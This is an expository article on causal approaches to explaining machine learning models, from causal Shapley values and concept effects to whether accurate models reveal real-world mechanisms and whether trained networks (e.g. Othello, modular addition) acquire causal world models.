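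Karimi concedes that correlation-based explanations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases and anomalies, and that the causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose. The more persuasive argument for causal models, even approximate ones, is that explanations based on mechanisms should hold up better than those based on correlations when circumstances change. Such a change typically alters only one causal mechanism and leaves the others as they were.

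### Both systems in one graph

Martin and Haufe describe a way of joining the two systems, which is to add the output to the causal graph of the world, with an arrow to it from each feature that the model uses. If the real features also stay separate from the entries in the record, as Janzing and colleagues propose, the breakfast example becomes:

- diabetes → real glucose ← real breakfast
- real glucose → glucose entry → output
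- real breakfast → carbohydrate entry → output

Input effects depend only on the arrows from the entries to the output, and outcome effects depend only on the arrows between the real variables. World-to-output effects depend on both sets of arrows.

Martin and Haufe doubt that adding the output helps, because conditioning on glucose would still create a spurious association between its causes. That association biases conditional Shapley values, but not methods that intervene on glucose instead of conditioning on it.

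### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the Shapley formula to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues start from the same expression but intervene on the entries. Here the interventions act on the real features, so their effects spread to other features before the model computes its output.

Adding a feature to the known set changes this average directly and indirectly. The direct part comes from giving the model the feature's actual value while the features still missing keep their previous distribution. The indirect part comes from the change in that distribution caused by the intervention.

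The patient who ate 110 units of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 149 gets an output of 0.38, compared with an average of 0.15. If carbohydrate comes first, setting it to 110 directly lowers the output by 0.0067 × 50, or about 0.34. It also raises expected glucose by 0.4 × 50 = 20, which indirectly adds 0.0168 × 20, or about 0.34, to the output. If glucose comes first, it is already fixed at 149 when carbohydrate enters, so the indirect effect is zero.

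| Order | Carbohydrate, direct | Carbohydrate, indirect | Carbohydrate, total | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate first | −0.34 | +0.34 | 0 | +0.23 |
| Glucose first | −0.34 | 0 | −0.34 | +0.57 |
| Average of both | −0.34 | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.40 |

In every row, the carbohydrate total and the glucose score add up to 0.23, the difference between the output and the average. The causal Shapley value for carbohydrate is −0.17. Martin and Haufe computed causal Shapley values for a model fitted to the same example and also found negative scores for high carbohydrate. They call this false because breakfast has no bearing on diabetes. The negative direct part is correct as a statement about the output. The total is harder to defend, because −0.17 is halfway between the world-to-output effect and the input effect, so it matches neither.

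*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) nevertheless says that such scores isolate a feature's total causal effect, and gives "High family income increased acceptance probability by 10%" as the kind of statement they allow. The breakfast example contradicts this, because half of the average comes from an order in which glucose can no longer respond to breakfast.

Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed earlier by Frye and colleagues, use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Only the first row of the table meets this condition, so carbohydrate gets 0, its true total effect on the output. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) reports that the asymmetric score also matches the total effect in a linear model β₁G + β₂D, where a gene G affects D with strength γ. The gene's score is β₁G + β₂γG, the sum of its direct and indirect effects.

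Heskes and colleagues point out that adding a causal arrow of zero strength can change asymmetric scores. Consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets an ordinary score of 1/4. If an analyst adds a zero-strength arrow from the first input to the second, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 1/2. The 0 is defensible as a total effect, because setting the first input alone doesn't change the average output, but it is wrong as a measure of whether the network uses that input.

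Causal Shapley values also bear on the dispute over credit for inputs that a model ignores. Heskes and colleagues consider a model βx₂, which ignores x₁. Both features have a mean of 0, and the expected value of X₂ given x₁ is αx₁. The score for the ignored input then depends on why the features correlate:

| Reason for the correlation | Conditional score for x₁ | Marginal score for x₁ | Causal score for x₁ |
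|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | αβx₁/2 | 0 | αβx₁/2 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | αβx₁/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden variable causes both | αβx₁/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | αβx₁/2 | 0 | αβx₁/2 |

In a model of bicycle hire that uses only the temperature, the season still affects the prediction because winter lowers the temperature. In a model of hotel bookings that uses only the season, a change in temperature would not affect the prediction, because it would not change the season. Conditional scores cannot distinguish these cases because they depend only on the correlations. Marginal scores cannot either, because they leave out all indirect effects.

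Heskes and colleagues tried the method on records of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13°C on both days, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 hires. Marginal scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal scores divided the credit between temperature and season, differently for the two days, because 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. Heskes and colleagues argue that people explain events by contrast with what is normal, which favours the causal scores. This argument supports the scores' plausibility, and the researchers leave it to future user studies to check.

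### When two pathways cancel

The total effect of a larger breakfast on the output is zero only because two large effects cancel. Suppose a patient takes a drug that slows digestion, so that each unit of carbohydrate raises glucose by 0.1 instead of 0.4. Fifty more units now add only 0.08 through glucose and still subtract 0.34 directly, so the output falls by about 0.25. A heavy breakfast could make the predictor miss a case of diabetes. As in Karimi's argument, only one mechanism in the world has changed, but a developer who knew only that the total effect was zero would have had no warning.

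Reporting the direct and indirect parts separately solves this problem, at least with few features. *Shapley Flow* (2020) goes further by assigning credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features. For the breakfast predictor, that would mean reporting −0.34 on the arrow from carbohydrate to the output and +0.34 along the route through glucose. In tests with linear models on income data, Shapley Flow was the only method that got both direct and indirect effects right. Marginal scores did well only on direct effects, and asymmetric scores only on indirect ones.

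All these methods require a causal graph of the world, though the method of Heskes and colleagues doesn't need a complete one. The analyst puts groups of features in causal order and decides, for each group, whether hidden causes or mutual influence produce the correlations within it. For the bicycle data, Heskes and colleagues assumed that the season affects the weather, and they admit they had no idea how to represent the relations between the weather variables. *Shapley Flow* also calls the graphs for its real datasets oversimplifications.

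The graph can be wrong and still fit the data. If an unrecorded habit, rather than the food itself, linked large breakfasts to high glucose, the data could look the same. But eating 50 more units would then lower the output by 0.34 instead of leaving it unchanged, and the causal Shapley value for carbohydrate would be −0.34 instead of −0.17. The input effect and the marginal Shapley value are −0.34 in both cases. This stability is an advantage for an auditor who has the model but not the graph.

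Computation is another difficulty. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* notes that, without extra structure, the time needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of features.

### The effect of a concept

With photographs and text, the things people want to reason about are not inputs at all. A network receives pixels, but a person may want to know whether it recognises bicycles by the cars that often appear beside them. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat such concepts as causes of the image, which in turn causes the output. For a concept C₀ that is either present (1) or absent (0), the concept effect is

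CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

where I is the image, f is the network and g is the process that produces images from concepts. Researchers who have the network know f exactly. They usually know much less about g, which for street photographs includes the objects, the lighting and the camera.

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on artificial images of a single bar, where they controlled g. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and each bar was red or green. In one dataset, 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars were red. The network's average output differed by 0.21 between red and green bars, but changing only a bar's colour did not change the output, so the concept effect of colour was 0. When the proportions were 99% and 1%, the difference in averages was 1.00 and the concept effect was 0.58, so the network had come to rely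 on colour, though less than the correlation suggested.

Under this measure, as in the model-focused view, a correlation between a network's output and a concept is not enough to show that the network uses the concept. But the measure's definition includes the process g, so the same network can have different concept effects for photographs from different places. A classifier might respond strongly to snow in one set of photographs and hardly at all in another where snow seldom covers anything the classifier relies on.

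The formula also assumes that someone can change one concept and leave the others alone, which may be impossible if the concepts exclude one another. For an image of a doctor, Goyal and colleagues imagine replacing a man with a woman in the same clothes and position. With a job application, it is less obvious what to hold fixed. More years of work experience tend to bring a more senior job title, and a screening model may use both. Changing experience while holding the title fixed gives the direct effect of experience, while letting the title change too gives the total effect, in which effects along different pathways can cancel, as in the breakfast example. *LIBERTy* (2026) measures the total effect. It passes a change in one concept through a causal model of the others, then generates the text and runs the network on it.

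The formula gives an average over many images. *CEBaB* (2022) also defines an individual version for language models, which compares the output for an actual text with the expected output for a text written in the same circumstances but with a different value of the concept. This is closer to what a rejected applicant would ask, but nobody can observe what the applicant would have written with a different career.

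Where Goyal and colleagues could not control g, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images, to imitate it. They used it to generate pairs of images that differed in one concept, then compared the classifier's outputs. For the heavily biased bars, this gave an estimated effect of 0.59, close to the true 0.58. A variant that starts from a given image and changes its concept gave only 0.30. For photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object, the true effect was 0.69, and the first method estimated 0.65 and the second 0.35. For blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, the true effect was unknown, so they compared their estimates with results from another image generator.

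The generator learns from the same correlated data as the classifier. If it has learned to add cars when asked for bicycles, a classifier that responds to cars will seem to respond to bicycles. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the class label itself has a large effect and that a random label unrelated to the image has almost none. Their generator passed both checks on images of coloured digits, but they warn that an estimate can still be wrong, because the data cannot show whether the generator has separated the concept from everything that usually accompanies it.

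## Can a faithful explanation of an accurate model show how the world works?

Scientists often train a network to predict something they do not fully understand, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a finding about the subject itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, cite examples from neuroscience, physics, economics and sociology. They argue that the last step does not follow, even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly. Their argument concerns claims about a phenomenon's structure, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, as opposed to regularities that are only useful for prediction. It runs as follows:

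1. To check a model's reliability, researchers compare its predictions with real outcomes.
2. To check an explanation's faithfulness, they compare it with the model.
3. Neither comparison uses any information about the phenomenon's structure.
4. Two models can give the same output for every input and compute it differently. If one works as the phenomenon does and the other does not, both can still pass both checks.
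5. Passing the checks therefore gives a scientist no reason to think that her model is the one that works as the phenomenon does.

If a scientist happens to have a model that matches how the world works, a faithful explanation of it will be true of the world. But another scientist with equally good test results could have a model that doesn't match, and a faithful explanation of that model would lead them to believe something false. Oh and Jin therefore attribute the first scientist's success to luck. Tracing the network's circuits doesn't help, because a circuit diagram only adds detail about the network.

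### X-rays, posture and a perfect model

Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases, starting with the easiest to detect. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the networks did well on images held back from training. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the output, showed that the networks relied partly on features that were not signs of disease, such as the edges of the image and the markers that label left and right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size.

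The positive and negative images came from different sources, so a marker could indicate the source and therefore the likely diagnosis. At new hospitals, where markers no longer indicated the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance. The saliency maps highlighted markers and lung damage in the same way. To tell which was spurious, the researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

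Testing a model at new hospitals would not expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that how patients are positioned for the X-ray could be such a feature, since part of the positioning was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets. Suppose one model relies on the lungs and another on the positioning, and both features match the diagnosis in every available group of patients. The two models would make the same predictions and get the same test scores. Testing them on more patients would help only if one of the features did not match the diagnosis in some of those patients.

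Testing a model on a single patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person would show whether it relied on signs of disease or on positioning. If there is no such patient, researchers could edit signs of disease into an image without changing the positioning, or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both methods require knowledge about the disease or the ward that researchers cannot get from the model.

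Finally, a model that relies on no misleading feature and is right for every input could still produce its outputs by a different mechanism from the phenomenon's (step 4). For some purposes, this matters less than the positioning problem. If researchers test a model against experimental results as well as ordinary observations, its accuracy can be evidence about what an intervention would change, even if the model works nothing like the phenomenon. Oh and Jin group causes and mechanisms together under "structure", but a doctor choosing a drug mainly needs to know its effect.

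Researchers could also build known causes into the network's design, so that a faithful explanation has to match the real causal structure. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, and that it can stop a model from substituting positioning for disease. But the researchers would then be getting back what they had put in. The design also leaves the network free to carry out each step in its own way, so the same doubt returns at a finer level of detail. (How often trained networks take on the structure of their data without such help is a separate, empirical question.)

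### Possible causes and actual causes

Oh and Jin still allow explanations to suggest hypotheses. They distinguish how-possibly explanations, which give a possible cause of something, from how-actually explanations, which give its real cause. Sullivan (2022) applies this distinction to neural networks in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*.

Sullivan's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only a checkerboard and two kinds of coins. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board eventually becomes segregated, even though no coin moves merely because it is in the minority. The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism, but not that they segregated any real city. Researchers found limited evidence for that only many years later.

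Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and argues that it limits what scientists can learn from a network more than the network's opacity does. Three networks that are about equally opaque illustrate this:

- **Melanoma.** One network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how melanomas look, so the link is strong. It helps explain why a doctor should biopsy a particular mole, though not why the patient developed cancer.
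- **Medical records.** A model called Deep Patient predicts illnesses, including schizophrenia, from patients' records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, which would make the frequency of tests uninformative. This suggests that the model relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.
- **Faces.** A third network guessed which of two people on a dating site was gay. Given five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

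Sullivan agrees with Oh and Jin that the decisive evidence has to come from outside the model, but they disagree about what a network offers without that evidence. Sullivan thinks Deep Patient already gives a how-possibly explanation, because it shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. But this doesn't show how someone could develop schizophrenia, whereas Schelling's model does show how a city could become segregated. Oh and Jin think a description of a network becomes a candidate hypothesis only when scientists can connect it with existing theory, evidence from better-understood systems or a possible test.

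Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also argues that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. In Jensen's view, the models find informational dependencies, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind them. This view fits Deep Patient better than the comparison with Schelling does. Deep Patient's predictions show that the records contain information about later illness, but not whether that information comes from the illness, its causes or doctors' habits.

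### Trusting a prediction

Someone deciding only whether to believe a prediction may not need to know the mechanism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. Oh and Jin accept this view for predictions but reject it for claims about structure.

But Durán does not equate reliability with accuracy. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It scored about 0.95 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result did not come from memorising the photographs.

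Durán nevertheless considers the network unreliable. Besides technical performance, Durán's indicators of reliability include how well an algorithm incorporates scientific concepts and expert knowledge, and whether its results survive debate, testing and replication. Crime depends on laws and social conditions, but the network used only faces. This standard therefore includes some of the outside knowledge that Oh and Jin say accuracy lacks. It rules out the face classifier, but a model that met it could still reach its predictions through a process different from the one that produces the phenomenon.

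### What accuracy does reveal about the world

Claims about associations are easier to support. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) shows how to draw such claims from a network whose individual weights a scientist can't interpret. Its example uses school pupils' records to examine how grades in mathematics vary with grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20.

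The single coefficient in a simple linear regression shows that pupils with one more point in Portuguese have, on average, 0.77 more in mathematics. But the regression predicts badly, with an average squared error of 16.0, compared with 12.4 for a linear model with all the recorded features and 8.9 for a neural network. No single weight in the network corresponds to the link between the two subjects, so Freiesleben and colleagues examine the network's outputs instead.

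The best possible predictor for squared error is m(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome Y among cases with the same features X. Let P be the Portuguese grade. Averaging the predictor's output over the pupils who have a particular grade p gives

E[m(X) | P = p] = E[Y | P = p]

The right-hand side is a fact about the pupils. The calculation is continuous, so a network close to the best predictor gives an answer close to the right one, and Freiesleben and colleagues show how to estimate the remaining error. In their data, the mathematics grade seemed to depend on the Portuguese grade only when the Portuguese grade was between about 8 and 17. Few pupils had Portuguese grades outside that range, and the confidence intervals there were wide.

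Explaining a more accurate model gives a more accurate description of associations in the world, provided that the explanation averages over realistic cases. Marginal Shapley values do not meet this condition, because calculating them involves running the model on combinations of features that may never occur. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a scientist could estimate many associations directly from the data. Using a network instead makes most sense when someone has already built a good one, or when the original data are hard to obtain.

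Freiesleben and colleagues say that these averages do not generally reveal causes, but they describe a few exceptions. An explanation of the model can also hold for the world if all the features cause the target and none affects another, or if the recorded features are enough to remove all confounding and the analyst averages over them correctly. The same is true if the model learned from experiments as well as observations and stays accurate under interventions. Outside a simulation like the gene experiment, a scientist has to establish such conditions separately.

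### Why larger discounts seemed to lose customers

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP package's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business. They train XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict who will renew. They give the model eight features but leave out how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has encountered.

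In the simulated causal graph, customers with a greater need for the product use it more, report more of the bugs they encounter and are more likely to renew. Sales staff give them smaller discounts. The company spends more on advertising to frequent users and customers with a recent upgrade, who are more likely to renew anyway. Sales calls increase renewals both directly and indirectly, by increasing customers' need for the product and their interactions with the company.

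Because Dillon and colleagues wrote the equations, they could set each feature by intervention and compare its true effect with its SHAP values:

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP values | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive, close to the true effect | Independent of the other features and of hidden causes |
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Customers with less need get larger discounts |
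| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Need and usage increase both reports and renewals |
| Advertising | None | Positive | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | The model gives much of the credit to interactions |

The model can still predict renewals well even though it misrepresents what causes them. Customers who report more bugs really are more likely to renew, so a finance department could use the model to estimate revenue. But adding bugs to the product would not increase renewals.

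The published equations also show how a helpful discount can look harmful. For a customer with a 50% chance of renewing, raising the discount from zero to half price, with everything else fixed, increases that chance to about 54%. Lowering the customer's need by one unit, or about one standard deviation, cuts it to about 22%. Customers with a need score of −1 get an average discount of 31%, compared with 19% for those with a score of 1. A large discount is therefore a sign of low need, which lowers the chance of renewal far more than the discount raises it.

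Advertising is a different problem, because the data include everything that influences it. XGBoost favours simple models, so it may use advertising as a convenient summary of usage and recent upgrades. Dillon and colleagues correct this with double machine learning, which estimates an effect in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
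3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and measure how the leftover variation in renewal depends on the leftover variation in advertising.

If advertising increased renewals, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades predicted would also renew more often than predicted. Dillon and colleagues found no evidence of this (p = 0.85), which is consistent with the true effect of zero.

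The same method fails for discounts. It estimates that discounts have a large negative effect, even after adjusting for every other recorded feature. Need was not recorded, so the variation in discounts that remains after the adjustment still partly reflects it. Better prediction from the same features would not reliably fix this.

Double machine learning also requires adjusting for the right features. Adjusting for interactions would remove part of the effect of sales calls, because calls work partly through interactions. Dillon and colleagues instead drop interactions from the predictive model, which brings the SHAP values for calls closer to the true effect. When the graph is uncertain, they generally consider it safer to adjust for a feature than to leave it out. That advice is wrong when the feature is a collider, as glucose is in the breakfast example.

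To learn what discounts do, the company could assign them at random, which would break their connection with need. When a full experiment is impossible, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial randomness. A company that can't make customers try a new feature, for example, could send a random group an email encouraging them to try it.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

A project from 2026 shows how an explanation can lead to a scientific finding that researchers then test separately. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis et al., 2025) describes a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Among other uses, Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the loose fragments of DNA in a person's blood.

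Pleiades could have been using any of a huge number of signals, and Prima Mente needed a shorter list before it could validate any of them in experiments. It worked with Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying networks' inner workings. Goodfire says on its *Life Sciences* page that patterns in the length of the DNA fragments dominated the model's decisions. By Oh and Jin's argument, this claim about Pleiades could be correct without revealing anything about the disease.

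Goodfire tested the idea with a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Goodfire also reports that a simple classifier based on the finding worked in an independent group of people.

The simple classifier showed that fragment lengths carry information about Alzheimer's in these data, regardless of how Pleiades uses them. The independent group made it less likely that the pattern came from a peculiarity of one set of samples, like the markers on the X-rays. It could not rule out a confounder present in both groups, such as a difference in age or blood sample handling, unless the researchers had accounted for it separately. Goodfire describes the robustness work as a pilot study.

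A diagnostic test does not need to measure a cause, but researchers looking for a treatment would need to know why the fragments differ. According to the trade publication GEN, fragment patterns reflect how cells package their DNA and how they die, which gives biologists a starting point. Prima Mente is also running studies that follow people over time. These could show whether the fragments change before symptoms appear, but an earlier change would not prove that the fragments, or whatever changes them, cause the disease.

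### Evidence from outside the model

The additional evidence needed to support a claim about the world depends on the claim. To show that fragment length is associated with Alzheimer's, researchers can measure it in new patients, preferably at clinics that collect and store blood differently. To show that discounts increase renewals, a company needs random assignment, or records of every important confounder and good reason to think none is missing. A claim about mechanism also requires evidence about the intermediate steps, for example from experiments that block one of them or from a similar system that scientists already understand. Oh and Jin leave open how much of this evidence is enough, and the amount will probably differ by field.

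An explanation of the model can still supply part of a causal claim. In the breakfast predictor, the weight on carbohydrate is −0.4 times the weight on glucose, and each unit of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by exactly 0.4. Someone who knows that breakfast and diabetes are independent causes of glucose can therefore work out breakfast's effect from the predictor's weights alone. Without that knowledge, the same calculation can give nonsense. In the earlier example of weekend sales, it would imply that every extra sale on Sunday reduced Saturday's sales by one. A hospital could check the figure of 0.4 by giving volunteers breakfasts of different sizes and measuring their glucose.

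## Do trained networks take on the causal structure of their data?

If training made networks compute their outputs the way the world produces its outcomes, a faithful explanation of a network would also be true of the world, and most of the dispute would be resolved. Two theorems give some reason to expect this of very capable systems. Experiments on small networks have given mixed results, and some researchers now impose the causal structure during training.

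### What it takes to adapt to every change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that sees some facts about its environment and makes one decision. The agent receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Prediction is a special case where the decision is the predicted label and a smaller error earns a higher utility. The agent's policy is its rule for turning what it sees into a decision. The policy's regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy.

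The environment then changes. Richens and Everitt consider every change that acts on one variable regardless of the values of the others, such as fixing its value, adding a constant to it or turning each yes into a no. They also consider mixtures of these changes, in which one is picked at random. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new environment.

The theorem states that if an agent has no regret after any of these changes, an observer can recover from its decisions the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If its regret is never more than a small δ, the observer can still recover an approximate causal model. The errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

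To illustrate the recovery with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of people would have gum disease if nobody smoked, and 40% would if everyone did. An agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a random person has gum disease, without seeing anything about that person. An observer who sees only the guesses wants to find the 20%.

The observer announces a mixed change. With probability q, nobody smokes. With probability 1 − q, an intervention gives everyone gum disease. The chance that the person has the disease is then

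0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

The best guess is "disease" when q is small and "no disease" when q is near 1. A perfect agent switches at q = 0.625, where the chance of disease is one half. The observer finds the unknown percentage p by solving pq + (1 − q) = ½ for q = 0.625, which gives p = 1 − 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.2.

If everyone smokes instead, the agent switches at q = 0.83, which gives p = 0.4. The two switching points differ, which shows that smoking affects gum disease. If the observer announces a change to the colour of people's fingertips, the agent switches at the same point whether they become yellow or clean. An agent that knew only the correlation between yellow fingertips and gum disease would switch at the wrong points and lose utility.

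Richens and Everitt tried this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, and learned the causal models from the agents' decisions. But the theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it cannot see, and the observer must know the utility function. The decision must not affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this condition. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

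### Learning about an environment from an agent's goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The agent acts repeatedly, and each action leads from one state to another with some probability. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

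Here too, an observer can learn the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability P. With its first action, the agent has to commit itself to one of two goals. Either the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. If it chooses "more than k" until k reaches about 70 and "at most k" from then on, P is about 0.7. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's error is no more than

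√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.07 if the agent can handle 101 subgoals and 0.02 if it can handle 1,001.

They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to partly observable environments.

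This theorem guarantees less causal knowledge than the one about changing environments. If two variables change at the same moment, the probabilities of moving between states are almost never enough to determine which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### Why neither theorem covers an ordinary predictor

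Richens and Everitt's result implies very little about a network trained on one fixed dataset. They recover the causal model from the way an agent's policy changes with its environment, but an ordinary classifier applies the same function in every environment. Suppose a faulty meter adds 20 units to every glucose reading. An agent that knew about the fault would subtract 20, but the breakfast predictor would apply the same function to the inflated readings, so its output would rise by 0.34 for every patient.

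A network's training data may not determine the causal structure behind them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a network that predicts a label from features that the label causes, as diabetes causes high glucose. Observations alone generally cannot show whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Training in many environments rewards learning causal structure more, but the network still can't learn what its data leave undetermined.

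The theorem about goals doesn't show that a classifier learns the causal structure of its data, because a classifier makes one prediction at a time. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on goals that concern only the next step even if its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities.

Even where the theorems apply, they concern an agent's decisions, not its activations. Richens and colleagues point out that the proofs establish only that a policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In the gum disease example, a network could store a long table that matches announced changes to correct guesses. An observer could infer from its guesses that smoking causes gum disease, yet the network would have no activation for smoking that influenced an activation for the disease.

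*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) contains another example. It studies networks trained on sequences from causal models of the form Y = βX + U, where the task is to say what Y would have been if X had been different. The textbook method is to work out the noise U from the observed values and then recompute Y. But the answer always equals

y + β(x′ − x)

where x and y are the observed values and x′ is the new value of X. A patient whose glucose was 129 after 60 units of carbohydrate would have had 129 + 0.4 × 50 = 149 after 110 units. A network can therefore give correct answers without computing the noise at all. To find out whether a network contains the causal structure of its data as pathways, researchers have to look inside it.

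### Othello

The best-known evidence that a trained network can take on the causal structure of its data comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which trained a small language model on records of Othello games, written as lists of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's pieces. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network was never given the board or the rules, but learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy.

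The researchers then trained probes to read the board position from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly, but nonlinear ones succeeded. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why linear probes had failed. The network records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A probe for colour has to combine this with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. Linear probes worked when they looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a simple intervention that this made possible. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations for an empty square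 was enough to make the network predict moves as if the current player had a piece there.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the analysis with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, trained a network on real games and tested it on random legal ones. The network was more likely to produce a legal move when its attention layers encoded a clear causal structure among the earlier moves. This result is a correlation, and it depends on the researchers' method of inferring causal structure from attention.

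Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, are less convinced. They reason that a network that has learned the board should rely on it when learning something new. They gave every possible position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks (trained them a little further) on a small sample. Then they checked whether the networks gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 after training on Othello and 0.71 without it. Training on Othello did help some other types of network, such as Mamba, whose score rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

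Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to draw the board. The drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The networks seemed to recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves were legal.

These findings are compatible. The interventions show that information about the board affects the predicted moves, so explaining a move in terms of the board can be faithful. The fine-tuning tests show that the network doesn't use the board as a general-purpose description of the game.

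Othello is also an unusually favourable case. Earlier moves produce the position, and the position determines which moves are legal, so prediction runs in the same direction as causation. Predicting legal moves is also hard without tracking most of the board. The breakfast predictor instead infers a possible cause, diabetes, from a high glucose reading, so its pathway from glucose to the diabetes score runs opposite to the causal arrow in the patient.

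### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition provides evidence that networks can learn different computations from the same data. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier research found that small networks could do such sums by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. On the clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

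*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks of similar design often use another method, which averages the two positions. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 7 and 1, because their midpoint is the centre itself. Networks often run several imperfect copies of this method in parallel, and a pair that fails in one copy may work in another.

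Small changes to a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. The sums and their answers stayed the same, so the data did not determine how the network computed the answers. This is weaker evidence about causal structure in the world, because addition has no single true mechanism for a network to copy.

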